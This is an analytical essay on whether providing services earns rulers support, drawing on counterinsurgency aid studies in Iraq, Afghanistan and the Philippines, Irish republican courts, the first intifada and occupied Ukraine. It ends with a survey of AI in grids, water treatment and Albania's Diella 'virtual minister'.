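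Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 20, *v* is 15, and *n* is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across many villages. The 35 per cent of villages where *n* is below 35 inform. If the government acts successfully on what it hears 60 per cent of the time, it will control 21 per cent of villages. Raising *g* to 30 increases the share that inform to 45 per cent and the share under control by six percentage points, to 27 per cent.

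If the government has few troops and can act on only 10 per cent of the tips it receives, the same extra services raise its control only from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent. The model therefore predicts that services will work much better with security than alone. *The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015) limits its wider framework to wars in which the government is more capable than the rebels, so the framework may not apply where the state is too weak to act on tips.

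The services must also be conditional. If the water would keep running under either side, the village gets its 20 whether or not it informs, so the water doesn't affect its decision. Only villages where *n* is below 15 will inform. This may be part of why the Afghan government got so little credit for the schools and clinics it paid for in Taliban areas. Villagers there didn't need to help the government to keep those services.

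Some services are easier to make conditional than others. Berman and colleagues think that policing and courts can depend entirely on who controls an area, and that health care and schooling can partly depend on it. A road is hard to take away, although it needs maintenance and somebody can block it. The American army's manual recommended conditions on economic aid, and officers seem to have followed this advice. In a 2010 survey of 210 people with authority over small military aid projects in Afghanistan, 61 per cent said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for anti-government groups.

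Rebels can respond with services and threats of their own. If they provide services worth *s*, and can inflict harm *r* on a community that has informed, the condition becomes

n < g + v − (r + s).

With *s* at 10 and *r* at 15, the original 35 falls to 10. So even a rebel group or a government that cares nothing for civilians has a reason to run a clinic. Berman and colleagues describe this as a formal version of competitive governance, but it differs from Kilcullen's theory in an important way. Kilcullen says it is irrelevant whether local people like the foreigners who run an operation, whereas the model includes dislike in *n*, and the government has to provide enough to outweigh it.

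Gratitude plays no part in this. A village might despise the government and still report a bomb because it wants to keep its clinic. Reporting the bomb counts as support because the government couldn't compel it, but the village would have much less reason to help if the clinic closed or the rebels offered a better one.

### Small projects in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. They compared military records of about 169,000 attacks with spending on nearly 30,000 small local projects. Almost all the money, about $3 billion, came from the Commander's Emergency Response Program, or CERP, which let American officers pay for things a neighbourhood needed. Spending averaged a little over $10 per resident every six months.

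The table shows the change in attacks per 100,000 residents per half-year associated with one extra dollar of spending per resident. The average district's rate was 58.6 attacks.

| What Berman and colleagues compared | Change in attacks per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Districts with more and less CERP spending, with no adjustments | +2.1 |
| The same, adjusted for sect, income and year | +1.2 |
| Changes within each district over time, 2004–8 | −1.1 |
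| Changes within each district, 2004–6 only | +0.4 (no clear effect) |
| Changes within each district, 2007–8 only | −1.6 |
| CERP projects of $50,000 or less, 2004–8 | −5.3 |
| CERP projects over $50,000, 2004–8 | −0.8 |
| Reconstruction outside CERP, 2004–8 | +0.1 (weak evidence of any effect) |

Aid looks harmful in the first row because officers sent money to the most violent places. When Berman and colleagues compared each district with itself at other times, more spending went with fewer attacks. The effect appeared only from 2007, when American troops moved out of large bases and into neighbourhoods. They think that living there taught officers what people needed, which would also explain why small projects did so well. A battalion could approve small projects largely on its own, but bigger ones needed permission from more distant officers.

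The other explanation is that 2007 also brought more troops. Berman and colleagues found a similar result when they left out Baghdad, where the extra soldiers were concentrated, so they credited the change in tactics. But a 2013 follow-up by Berman, Felter and colleagues, *Modest, Secure, and Informed*, found that aid reduced violence more where troop strength was high, as well as where projects were small and development experts were available. That fits the model better, because in the model services need soldiers who can act on information.

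About 90 per cent of American reconstruction money went to projects outside CERP, and Berman and colleagues found no sign that this spending reduced violence. They suggest this may be because the projects came without conditions, the planners knew too little about local needs, or oversight was poor.

The evidence on water and power is weak. In 2007–8, spending on water and sanitation was associated with slightly fewer attacks, but the result was only marginally significant and was not distinguishable from zero when Baghdad was excluded. Electricity spending had no clear effect, but the recorded spending averaged less than one cent per resident per half-year, far too little to show what a reliable grid would do. The data also record dollars spent, not hours of power supplied, so they don't distinguish a district where the money bought a broken generator from one where it restored power.

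Fewer attacks don't necessarily mean more loyalty, and the study didn't count tips. Berman and colleagues accept that services might have reduced violence in another way, such as by settling grievances or winning over local leaders. They doubt that jobs explain the reduction, because districts with higher unemployment had less violence.

The study also excludes the attacks on civilians that Berman and colleagues could identify. This omission matters because their own model implies that better services will make retaliation against civilians more likely. If more communities inform, rebels have more informers to punish. A district with fewer bombs aimed at soldiers but more murders of suspected informers would appear in the table as a success.

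Aid did not start the fall in violence either. Attacks in Sunni areas began to drop in autumn 2006, when leaders in Anbar province turned against foreign militants and started talking to the Americans. This was before the new tactics spread across the country. Berman and colleagues treat the leaders' shift as a change in *n*, meaning that the community's preferences had changed for reasons outside the model.

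### Five hundred Afghan villages

The best evidence on aid and attitudes comes from a randomized trial of the National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme. Each village that took part elected a council of men and women and received a grant of $200 per household, up to $60,000. The council then chose projects with the villagers, such as drinking water, irrigation canals, roads or a generator.

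*Winning Hearts and Minds through Development* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2012) describes an experiment in 500 villages, 50 in each of ten districts. The researchers sorted the villages into similar pairs and picked one from each pair at random to join the programme in 2007. The other 250 had to wait until after the study. Random selection avoided the problem that had made aid in Iraq look harmful.

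They surveyed the villages again in 2009. Eight of the districts were in the interior, and two were in Nangarhar, a province on the Pakistani border where violence had been much higher from the start.

| Effect of the programme by 2009 | Eight interior districts | Two border districts |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | No clear change | Up about 9 per cent |
| Share who felt better off than a year earlier | Up about 5 points | Much the same as in the interior |
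| Views of government officials | Better, by 4 points for the national police and 8 for members of parliament | No improvement, and worse for the president and the police |

People in the interior thought better of their rulers although their incomes barely changed, while people near the border thought worse of the president even though their incomes rose. More families moved into border villages that had the programme than into those that didn't, so it evidently offered something people wanted, but it didn't make them any fonder of the government.

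The timing makes it even harder to attribute the better opinions to the services supplied. Only 18 per cent of the projects were finished when the interviewers came back, so most people could not have been grateful for water or power they already had. They may have been hopeful about the project, or pleased that somebody had asked them what the village needed. Every village in the programme got both the election and the money, so Beath and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of the grant.

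A general weakness of the evidence is that neither the Iraqi study nor the Afghan trial shows whether people judge a government by their access to a service, its quality, how fairly officials share it out, or whether anyone listens to complaints. The Afghan survey also asked about attitudes to officials, which are closer to support than to legitimacy.

In the early results, villagers in the programme felt safer but did not report fewer incidents, while military records showed a fall in violence that began only after a year or more. In the final results, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025), *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies*, found that the programme reduced violence in the interior and increased it near the border. The American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), adds that the benefits in the interior lasted four years.

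In 2012 the researchers thought the aid had failed near the border because aid could keep an insurgency from spreading but could not contain one that was already violent. By 2025 they attributed the failure to who the insurgents were. Fighters in the interior were mostly local men who relied on villagers for food, shelter and information, so they suffered when villagers turned against them. Many of the fighters near the border came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan. They could risk attacking projects and intimidating residents because they didn't need the residents' help.

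According to AEA, the researchers checked whether ethnicity, opium or the initial level of violence could explain the difference, and concluded that they could not. But the explanation rests on two districts in one province. Villages within those districts were randomly assigned to the programme, but the presence of outside fighters was not random, so the two districts may have differed from the other eight in unmeasured ways. None of the ten districts was in the south, where the war was worst.

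### When aid brought attacks

In the Philippines, a similar programme seems to have caused deaths before it had spent any money on projects. KALAHI-CIDSS was the government's main anti-poverty programme from 2003 to 2008, with a budget of $180 million financed by the World Bank. It gave municipalities about $6,000 per village for small works that residents proposed. This was about 15 per cent of a typical municipality's annual budget, and most received it three times.

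Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province could join. In a province with 20 municipalities, the fifth poorest was eligible and the sixth was not, although the two were probably very similar. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compared municipalities just above and below the cutoff, using the armed forces' records of the conflict.

Eligible municipalities suffered between 0.07 and 0.11 more casualties a month than ineligible ones while the programme ran. The sample average was 0.08, so the programme roughly doubled casualties. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme caused between 470 and 720 additional casualties over three years. In the year before preparations began, casualties had been almost identical on both sides of the eligibility line.

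Most of the increase came in the six months before the programme officially started, while officials were explaining it to residents and before municipalities had committed to it. There were 0.25 to 0.39 extra casualties a month during this period. Insurgents started most of the incidents, and government forces suffered most of the losses. The increase involved communist and Muslim separatist rebels but not ordinary criminal gangs.

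Crost and colleagues considered two explanations for the early attacks. Rebels might have wanted a share of the money, and attacked to show local officials what would happen if they didn't pay. Or they might have wanted to sabotage the programme because they expected it to make the government more popular. The timing fits sabotage better, because attacks before a municipality had signed up could still keep the programme out. Some eligible municipalities did pull out, and the agency dropped others because it feared for its staff. Attacks by criminal gangs didn't increase, which also points towards sabotage, because gangs would presumably have wanted the money too. The published version, *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014), describes the results as consistent with sabotage.

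If that is right, the rebels believed that aid wins people over. But their attacks are evidence of what they expected, not of what villagers felt. Rebel commanders, like American generals, may have overestimated how grateful aid makes people.

An earlier study based on newspaper reports found that the same programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues think the military records they used are more complete, since the newspaper data contained far fewer incidents. Soldiers are unlikely to get the number of their own dead wrong, though they might misreport other things.

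The contrast with Iraq probably has a lot to do with speed and protection, since slow, visible and unguarded aid gives rebels both a reason to attack and the time to do it. American officers could pay for a small project before insurgents had time to plan around it, and soldiers were already nearby. The Philippine programme was announced months ahead, and a civilian agency ran it without coordinating directly with the army.

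Rebels are not the only people who attack services. In central Baghdad in 2006, an American battalion used CERP money to pay for rubbish collection, and gunmen soon began attacking the trucks. The battalion recorded these like any other attacks. An officer told Berman and colleagues that the battalion's commander later learned the gunmen worked for the owner of a rival rubbish company who wanted the contract. The residents may well have wanted clean streets, but that had little effect on whether the trucks got through.

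### Who gets the credit?

Services and aid can win a ruler support through gratitude only if people know who provides them. The government managed the Afghan programme, foreign donors paid for it, and charities carried it out, so people could have credited any of them. To help the government get the credit, staff introduced the programme as a government one, and each finished project had a sign naming the central government as its sponsor.

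The credit spread well beyond the central government. Beath and colleagues found that villagers in the interior districts also thought better of charities, judges and the foreign soldiers, who did not run the programme. Members of parliament gained the most. Villagers may have credited everyone they associated with the government's side, or they may have been in a better mood when interviewers asked about each official. Either way, labelling the projects doesn't seem to have directed their gratitude very precisely.

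This spillover helped the government, but elsewhere people have given the credit to a rival. The Taliban won goodwill by supervising teachers whom Kabul and its donors paid, presumably because villagers saw who made the teachers turn up but not who funded them. The System in Tivoli Gardens may have gained goodwill in the same way by handing out state contracts. Whoever handles the last step in providing a service seems well placed to get the credit, but also exposed to blame if the service fails.

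More aid may not help. Poulter's (2026) doctoral thesis, which draws on the twelve years of CERP spending in Afghanistan, found that people in districts with more aid had worse opinions of national, provincial and local government. This held after adjusting for several other differences between districts and people. It is still only an association, because officers may have sent money to places where people already disliked the government, just as they sent it to violent districts in Iraq. The trial is better evidence of aid's effects, but it covered one programme in which villagers chose the projects, and much of the aid in Afghanistan did not work like that.

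People may also stop noticing a service that works. Revkin suspected that this happened in Mosul under the Islamic State, and in Idlib, protesters wanted the leader of HTS gone three years after Turkish electricity arrived. Both groups had also become more repressive or more expensive to live under, so neither case proves that people had stopped noticing the service. The four-year gains in the Afghan interior suggest that goodwill can last a while, but nobody has followed villagers long enough to learn whether a pump still improves their opinion of the government after working for twenty years.

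## What have resisters offered against rulers who ran the services?

Resisters have found things to offer even when the ruler already ran services such as the courts, water and pensions, though Kilcullen's theory suggests they would have little left to promise. In Ireland between 1919 and 1921, they offered a rival service. In the West Bank and Gaza, and later in the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupied, they could not replace most of what the ruler provided and had to offer other things.

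### Irish courts in barns and town halls

Sinn Féin, the party that wanted an independent Irish republic, won most of Ireland's seats in the British general election of December 1918. Its members refused to sit in London and instead set up their own parliament in Dublin, Dáil Éireann. Until a truce in July 1921, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), whose members were also called Volunteers, fought a guerrilla war against British rule. Britain still had judges, police and courthouses across the island, but by the summer of 1920 many of its courts had no cases to hear.

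People were taking their disputes to republican courts. Dorney, in *The Rise and Fall of the Dáil Courts, 1919-1922*, traces these courts to the west of Ireland, where smallholders who wanted more land were occupying fields and driving cattle off big farms. Local Sinn Féin branches set up arbitration courts to calm these disputes, which also threatened prosperous farmers on the republican side. The Dáil adopted the idea in 1919, but Dáil 100's *Arbitration courts* says the scheme made little progress outside County Clare. In May 1920 Austin Stack, the Dáil's minister for home affairs, announced a system of parish courts with three elected arbiters each. On 29 June the Dáil gave its courts criminal powers and the authority to enforce their rulings.

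Parish courts heard petty crimes and claims under £10. District courts heard appeals and claims of up to £100, and circuit judges and a supreme court dealt with the rest. The former judge Mary Kotsonouris writes in History Ireland's *Revolutionary Justice* that local conventions of Sinn Féin clubs, trades councils, councillors, Volunteers and republican women elected the parish judges. The courts handled boundary disputes, debts, assaults, thefts and sometimes strikes.

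The republican courts applied the law as it stood in January 1919, which was almost entirely British common law. Ireland is an unusually useful case because litigants chose between two sets of courts with nearly the same rules, so the content of the rules can't explain much of their choice. Republican leaders discouraged departures from the old law. When a Dublin court ruled that borrowers need not repay a moneylender who had charged 800 per cent interest, Stack reversed the decision.

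The courts had no prisons, so they found other ways to enforce their rulings. Irish Newspaper Archives' *Irish War of Independence* describes a hearing in Callan, County Kilkenny, where three men accused of theft agreed to leave the parish for a year while senior British police officers looked on. In Galway, when tenants who had occupied farmland refused to accept a ruling against them, Volunteers rowed them to an island in a lake and left them there until they agreed. A witness in IrishCentral's *What exactly were Republican Courts and Police?* says that near Athlone, both sides in big land cases had to pay large deposits before the hearing to guarantee that they would obey the verdict. Debts were harder to collect. A Limerick shopkeeper complained in April 1922 that he still hadn't received the £131 a court had awarded him a year before.

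Figures on the courts' activity are patchy. Cork Independent's *Remembering 1920* recounts Sinn Féin's announcement that 41 courts had sat in 24 counties in less than two weeks of June 1920, but that was Sinn Féin's own publicity. Britain began arresting judges and court officials that autumn, and hearings moved into barns and creameries. By early 1921 the courts' activity had fallen by two-thirds. It recovered after the truce, and when the new Irish government abolished the courts in 1922, they left more than 5,000 judgments for a commission to resolve.

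### Better service, loyalty or threats?

The republican courts were cheap, quick and close to home, and even people who opposed independence used them. In July 1920 Winston Churchill, then Britain's war secretary, told a meeting at the House of Commons about loyalists who could get no redress from the ordinary courts but had been treated well by Sinn Féin's. His remarks appear in *Defying the IRA?*, a history of how the IRA put pressure on civilians and policemen and how some of them resisted.

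But the British courts were failing largely because republicans had set out to undermine them. From 1917 activists shunned the police, and some later threatened them and their families. Of 108 Irish-born policemen who resigned between 1919 and 1921 citing intimidation, *Defying the IRA?* counts 91 who blamed threats to their families or pressure from relatives. As violence grew, the police withdrew to their barracks.

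Serious trials also needed jurors. Coen (2020) describes in *A law unto themselves* how Volunteers stopped vehicles on the road to Galway in July 1920 and called out jurors' names at a railway station, ordering them not to go on. Of the 250 jurors the court summoned, 19 turned up. In County Cork, 12 of 296 did. Some jurors were glad of the excuse. Volunteers in Leitrim kidnapped several with their permission, so that they would not have to pay the fine for staying away. Attendance figures therefore don't show how many jurors stayed away willingly and how many did so out of fear.

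Republicans first stopped the British courts in Ireland from working competently, so they did not have to win only by offering something better. They could do this because the courts depended on Irish jurors, witnesses and policemen. This still fits Kilcullen's theory, which allows a group to win by weakening its rival.

The best evidence that national loyalty mattered comes from the north, where most people wanted to remain British. The Belfast Pogrom (2024) reports that the police and British courts did not lose public support there as they did elsewhere. RTÉ reports that the Dáil courts operated throughout the island except in Belfast and County Antrim. If low cost and speed had been enough, the Dáil courts should have drawn some unionists there too. However, the IRA was also less able to threaten people in the north-east, so loyalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

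The truce gives a slightly better test, because the fighting had stopped and Britain was suppressing the republican courts less. The courts took on much new business, especially from companies and local authorities, and a proclamation that threatened them in January 1922 caused an outcry. But by then the republicans also looked like the winners, so a litigant who wanted a lasting judgment had good reason to use their courts whatever he thought of the republic.

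There is plenty of evidence of intimidation. In Kilrush, someone who refused to take a case to the republican court faced gunshots and a boycott. In Nenagh, Edward Egan said that the IRA had threatened him and his neighbours to keep them from going to the British assizes, and that only he went. *Defying the IRA?* concludes that the stronger side in a district could largely dictate what civilians did. By June 1921 no republican courts were sitting in two parts of Cavan, and people there were going back to the British courts until Volunteers stepped in.

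The historian David Fitzpatrick, whose work the book draws on, thought litigants tended to choose whichever court they expected to favour them. One man in West Cavan lost a case in the British courts, paid the £3 he owed, and then asked for a republican court to hear it again. People came to the republican courts for the service, out of loyalty or out of fear, and the records don't show how many came for each reason.

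Loyalty did not guarantee obedience. In December 1920 the IRA in Castleisland, County Kerry, demanded £4 from Edmund Griffin towards its weapons. Griffin supported the IRA. His son was a Volunteer, and he had given hay to a Volunteer's father after Crown forces burned the man's outhouse. But neighbours with more valuable property had to pay only £2 10s, so Griffin offered that amount and refused to pay more because he thought the IRA's rule unfair.

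The Dáil's boycott of Belfast firms met the same difficulty on a larger scale. It began in August 1920, after Protestants drove Catholic workers out of the city's shipyards. Belfast was usually the cheapest or most convenient place for southern traders to buy goods, so obeying cost them money. The boycott worked well in Monaghan, where the IRA destroyed forbidden goods and published the names of offenders, but it was weak in most other counties. The courts may have attracted more willing cooperation than the boycott because they offered people something they could use.

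### Rising incomes and a revolt in the West Bank and Gaza

Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip in June 1967. For the next twenty years its military government was involved in almost everything residents needed, including water, electricity, travel permits and jobs. In December 1987 Palestinians began the mass uprising known as the first intifada.

Income per person in the territories at least doubled between 1968 and 1980, largely because Palestinians could take jobs in Israel. Growth was much slower in the 1980s. By 1987, more than a third of the territories' workers worked in Israel.

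In *Israel's occupation* (2008), the political scientist Neve Gordon argues that the services Israel provided to Palestinians were a means of control. He describes a "politics of life" in the early years, when Israel helped Palestinians plant more than 600,000 trees in Gaza and gave farmers improved seeds. He examines water, electricity, health care and schooling alongside surveillance and torture. According to Publishers Weekly, Gordon holds that such measures made the occupation seem normal in its first years, which let a supposedly temporary arrangement become permanent.

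He also argues that they helped to cause the revolt. In *Neve Gordon's contribution to the Middle East debate*, a 2009 review on History News Network, Keshet explains Gordon's idea of "excesses", the unintended results of a method of control. Israel let Palestinians open several universities to help make life normal. But it also restricted Palestinian industry and services, so there were few jobs for the graduates, and many of them went into politics. This could happen even while public services worked and graduates had more money than their parents.

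Gordon argues that an Israeli policy of separating Palestinians from their land, while still using the land and its water, underlay this. Israel could offer a labourer higher wages, but because it did not make the residents citizens, he could not vote for the government that issued his work permit. Palestinian nationalists could promise him a state of his own.

Gordon's argument is hard to test because people staying quiet can be read as a sign that the services controlled them, and a revolt as a sign that the services produced an excess. The argument would be stronger if Gordon specified in advance which measures should backfire, and for whom.

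The long quiet has simpler explanations. The Israeli army had crushed the armed groups in Gaza by the early 1970s, and Israel deported many organisers. Anyone who needed a permit had a lot to lose by protesting, and many Palestinians expected exiled leaders or Arab armies to free them. In the 1980s, growth slowed, Israeli settlements spread, and the army became harsher, while Palestinians who had lived their whole lives under occupation were reaching adulthood. Because these changes overlapped, the timing of the revolt doesn't show which mattered most.

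West Bank residents' quiet did not mean that they consented to Israeli rule. When Israel let West Bank towns elect their councils in 1976, candidates sympathetic to the Palestine Liberation Organization won in most of the larger towns. Most residents kept using Israeli permits and electricity for another eleven years before the uprising.

During the intifada, neighbourhood groups called popular committees organised strikes, shared out food, planted vegetable gardens and taught children at home when the army closed the schools. Hundreds of Palestinian policemen resigned. Israel outlawed the committees in 1988. In Beit Sahour, a town near Bethlehem, residents stopped paying taxes to the military government. In the autumn of 1989 the army sealed off the town for about six weeks and seized furniture, machinery and stock in place of the taxes, but many residents still refused to pay.

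Dependence on Israel limited what the committees could ask of people. They could replace a teacher or a grocer, but they had no power station and could not replace the jobs in Israel. The uprising's leaders mostly told people to boycott Israeli goods that had a Palestinian substitute, and many labourers kept crossing into Israel between strikes because their families needed the wages. A tax strike was easier to attempt because it required no rival supplier, but the town could not stop soldiers from taking its property. The committees mainly offered self-rule, some practical help and the dignity of taking part, which was enough to sustain a revolt for several years against the government that controlled the water and the jobs.

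### Passports for pensions in occupied Ukraine

Russia has made its services in occupied Ukraine conditional on taking Russian citizenship. It invaded in February 2022 and claimed to annex four regions that autumn. *Forced displacement from territory of Ukraine occupied by the Russian Federation* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes how Russian authorities gradually restricted health care, pensions, humanitarian aid, jobs and property ownership to people with Russian passports. A decree with a final deadline of 10 September 2025 threatened Ukrainians with deportation if they had neither taken a passport nor obtained permission to stay. People who had recently left told OHCHR for an earlier report that living there without Russian citizenship had become nearly impossible, citing difficulties such as paying for electricity. The Council of Europe found that Russia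 was still imposing citizenship in the year to March 2026, according to LB.ua's *Russia Systematically Violates Human Rights in Occupied Ukrainian Territories* (2026).

By December 2025, OHCHR understood that most residents who had not taken Russian citizenship had left, so Russian passport holders are probably a large majority of those who remain. That is a very high level of compliance, but it is weak evidence of belief. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2026) describes a 74-year-old woman who had fled Mariupol and travelled from Germany to Russia in 2024 to register her flat. Officials would not accept her Ukrainian passport, so she took a Russian one, solely to keep her home. A 21-year-old man told OHCHR that he got a passport in 2023 so that he could move around. He fled when the authorities then told him to register for military service.

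Russia is not a competent provider, at least in the east. Gittoes (2026), in *Russia's Coercive Occupation of Ukraine*, reports widespread failures of heat, power and water. Sievierodonetsk has about 45,000 people, down from 140,000, and a single ambulance crew. Occupied Ukraine therefore can't show how people would respond to a ruler who ran the services well. It does suggest that a bad provider can still get compliance if people have nowhere else to go for a pension or a doctor. Violence also contributes to compliance. OHCHR interviewed 16 employees of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and 13 said the authorities had detained them for refusing to comply. At least 8 suffered torture or ill-treatment. Because people also faced violence, nobody can say how many would have taken Russian passports for the pension alone.

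The rules on housing have been erratic. Owners had until January 2028 to re-register their homes under Russian law, but in late 2025 the authorities brought the deadline forward to July 2026. The law did not explicitly require a Russian passport, but officials routinely refused Ukrainian ones. In October 2025 a court in Mariupol transferred a flat to the authorities even though the owner was known, had no utility debts and was trying to register it. She was too ill to travel, and a relative was living there. Human Rights Watch found 8,116 such property cases on court websites.

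The authorities also use utilities to find homes to seize. An unpaid bill or an outdated utility contract can count as evidence that a flat is "ownerless". Kyiv Independent's *Human Rights Watch condemns Russia's unlawful property seizures in occupied Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Resistance Center, which is not a neutral source, claims officials in Mariupol have been cutting off utilities to flats to see which are empty.

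A law of December 2025 lets the authorities give these homes to Russian passport holders, including local officials, teachers and health workers. Ukraine recognises none of the transfers. A nurse who moves into one of these homes would probably lose it if Ukraine retook the area, so she has a reason to want Russian rule to last, much like a family that has won land in a Taliban court.

The clearest evidence on attitudes comes from people who left. A UN survey asked displaced Ukrainians whether they would go home if the war ended with Russia still holding the territory it occupies. Six per cent of people from occupied areas said yes, compared with 26 per cent of people from areas near the front line and 42 per cent of those from elsewhere. Most people from occupied areas evidently saw the occupation as a reason to stay away, though some may also have lost their homes. But people who dislike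 Russian rule are more likely to leave, so the survey can't show what those who stayed believe.

Nobody knows how many of the remaining residents think Russia has a right to rule them, and asking them would not settle it either. One woman got 15 years in prison in August 2025 after painting "Mykhailivka is Ukraine" on a wall in her street. Global Issues' *UN report details 'climate of fear' in Russian occupied areas of Ukraine* (2024) says that the authorities encouraged people to inform on one another, which left them afraid of friends and neighbours. According to Gittoes, some residents do cooperate with the authorities, though her sources included resistance networks and Ukrainian military intelligence. Russia has not let OHCHR into the territory.

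Ukraine offered people under occupation online lessons, a refusal to recognise the seizures, and above all somewhere else to live, but it could not pay for a doctor in Sievierodonetsk or turn the heating back on. By late 2025 it had registered more than 878,000 displaced people from occupied territory, though many had fled the fighting rather than the occupation's rules. Some left for the sake of dignity, and a woman who crossed over in October 2025 said she felt she could "finally breathe and speak". Others wanted protection from conscription, or schools that would not teach their children to glorify the invasion. Life after leaving was often hard, because Ukraine did not always recognise their qualifications or work history and gave many of them little help with housing. Ukraine has also been unable to give those who stayed a credible date for the end of the occupation, which gives them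 good reason to take the Russian passport.

### What unarmed people can withhold

Kilcullen's theory is about competition among armed actors, but the military scholar David Last (2016) argues in *Kilcullen (2013) Out of the Mountains* that the answer to violence is civil organisation that is independent of armed groups and sometimes opposes them. Last says that Kilcullen mentions the Liberian women who organised against their country's civil war but misses this larger point.

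Last was once sceptical, but changed his mind after reading *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between rebels with and without courts, because people may choose unarmed methods where they are already more likely to succeed.

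Kilcullen could reply that a popular committee is also a system of rules, like the one he praised Somaliland's clans for building. But that would extend the competition beyond armed actors, and he would have to explain why people sometimes follow a committee that can't protect or punish them much.

The Irish case only partly supports Last's argument. Trades councils and parish conventions helped run the courts, but armed men backed them. The popular committees fit it better because they relied mainly on strikes, boycotts and mutual help, although many young Palestinians also threw stones.

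Refusal hurts a ruler when the ruler needs the people who refuse. An Irish juror could stop a trial by staying away, but a Mosul resident who smoked at home did the Islamic State almost no harm. Staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant also had skills that Russia wanted, which is presumably why it pressed them so hard to sign contracts with its state nuclear company. More than 5,300 of them had left occupied territory by the end of 2025. Russia has tried to rely less on such people by offering Russian doctors, teachers and officials salaries and cheap mortgages to move in. As it fills more of these posts, a Ukrainian's refusal to work for it will matter less.

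## What do AI systems run today, and do people accept their decisions?

The engineers who run power stations and waterworks are hard to replace, so any ruler who needs those services has reason to fear that they will refuse to cooperate. An AI system would need them less if it already did most of their work, but as of late 2026, AI in essential services mostly advises people or does narrow tasks under their supervision. No population lives under an AI that both sets and enforces the rules, so the evidence on whether people would accept such a ruler is indirect.

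### Electricity, water and food

Much of the electricity grid has run automatically for decades without AI. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT uses a program that calculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping every power line within its limits. The program follows a fixed procedure and doesn't learn from data, so engineers can work out afterwards why it gave an instruction.

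Systems that learn from data have a smaller role. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents them as a way to improve forecasts and to give control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. Staff with only seconds to act may well accept any recommendation they get, but they are free to reject it.

People still make the hardest decisions. In February 2021, a winter storm froze Texas power stations and the grid came within minutes of collapse. Staff at ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered local utilities to cut off customers, and the utilities chose which neighbourhoods lost power. An AI system that made that choice would be governing people, unlike one that forecasts tomorrow's demand.

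Grid companies also prepare to work without their software. The American industry's mandatory standards include yearly training in restarting the grid after a blackout. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Some water companies let AI act more directly. At K-water's treatment plant in Hwaseong, South Korea, AI sets the dose of the chemicals that clean the water while staff monitor it. The main danger in such plants is that the AI malfunctions. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to using AI in the equipment that runs essential services, the American infrastructure-security agency CISA and agencies from six other countries warn that AI can bypass a safety process and that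 a model of a physical process can become less accurate over time. For example, a model that learned its doses in wet years might get them wrong in a drought.

An override is useful only if operators can tell when to use it. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warned in December 2024 that less human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the network. In May 2025 CISA and three other American agencies told operators to practise running their equipment by hand, which suggests that some were not doing so. Small utilities can still run their equipment this way. When hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, staff took the system offline and ran it manually.

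Supermarkets use software to predict sales and order stock. They can do this work by hand, but it costs more. After a cyberattack in spring 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer switched to manual processes. Its shops stayed open, but it told investors that it had less food available and higher waste and delivery costs.

Freight companies are also trying out driverless lorries. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorries' manufacturer asked for one, though the software still did all the driving. The software controls the lane and speed, but people still decide what the lorry carries and who receives it.

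### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than other countries in giving an AI system a public office, at least on paper. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. The state agency AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

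The constitution allows only human beings to be ministers. The president's decree therefore left Diella off the list of ministers and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up the "virtual minister" and for how it works, so he can legally override it. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for Diella's decisions.

Diella has made few decisions so far, if any. A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that its part in public tenders was still unclear a year later. The head of the procurement agency had told investigative journalists that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. The actor who provided Diella's face and voice has sued the government, saying she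 agreed to portray an assistant but not a minister.

Diella has done more as an assistant. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports a claimed record of more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 officially sealed documents. People are likely to welcome a quicker certificate, and nobody else loses when they get one. Awarding a tender would be a much better test of whether people accept an AI's authority, because some bidders lose.

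Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI and accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the authorities took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing. Even so, the allegations point to a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who write a program's specifications and choose its data can still be bribed.

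Rama has since changed the plan. On 17 November 2026, he announced a second system, Gjoni, which will also work on procurement (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that losing bidders would at first want to check every page and would be able to, contrary to what he had said at the start. He hopes this will eventually convince people that the winners deserved to win.

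The economy minister set a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into public procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, so it may take a while to find out whether people accept its decisions.

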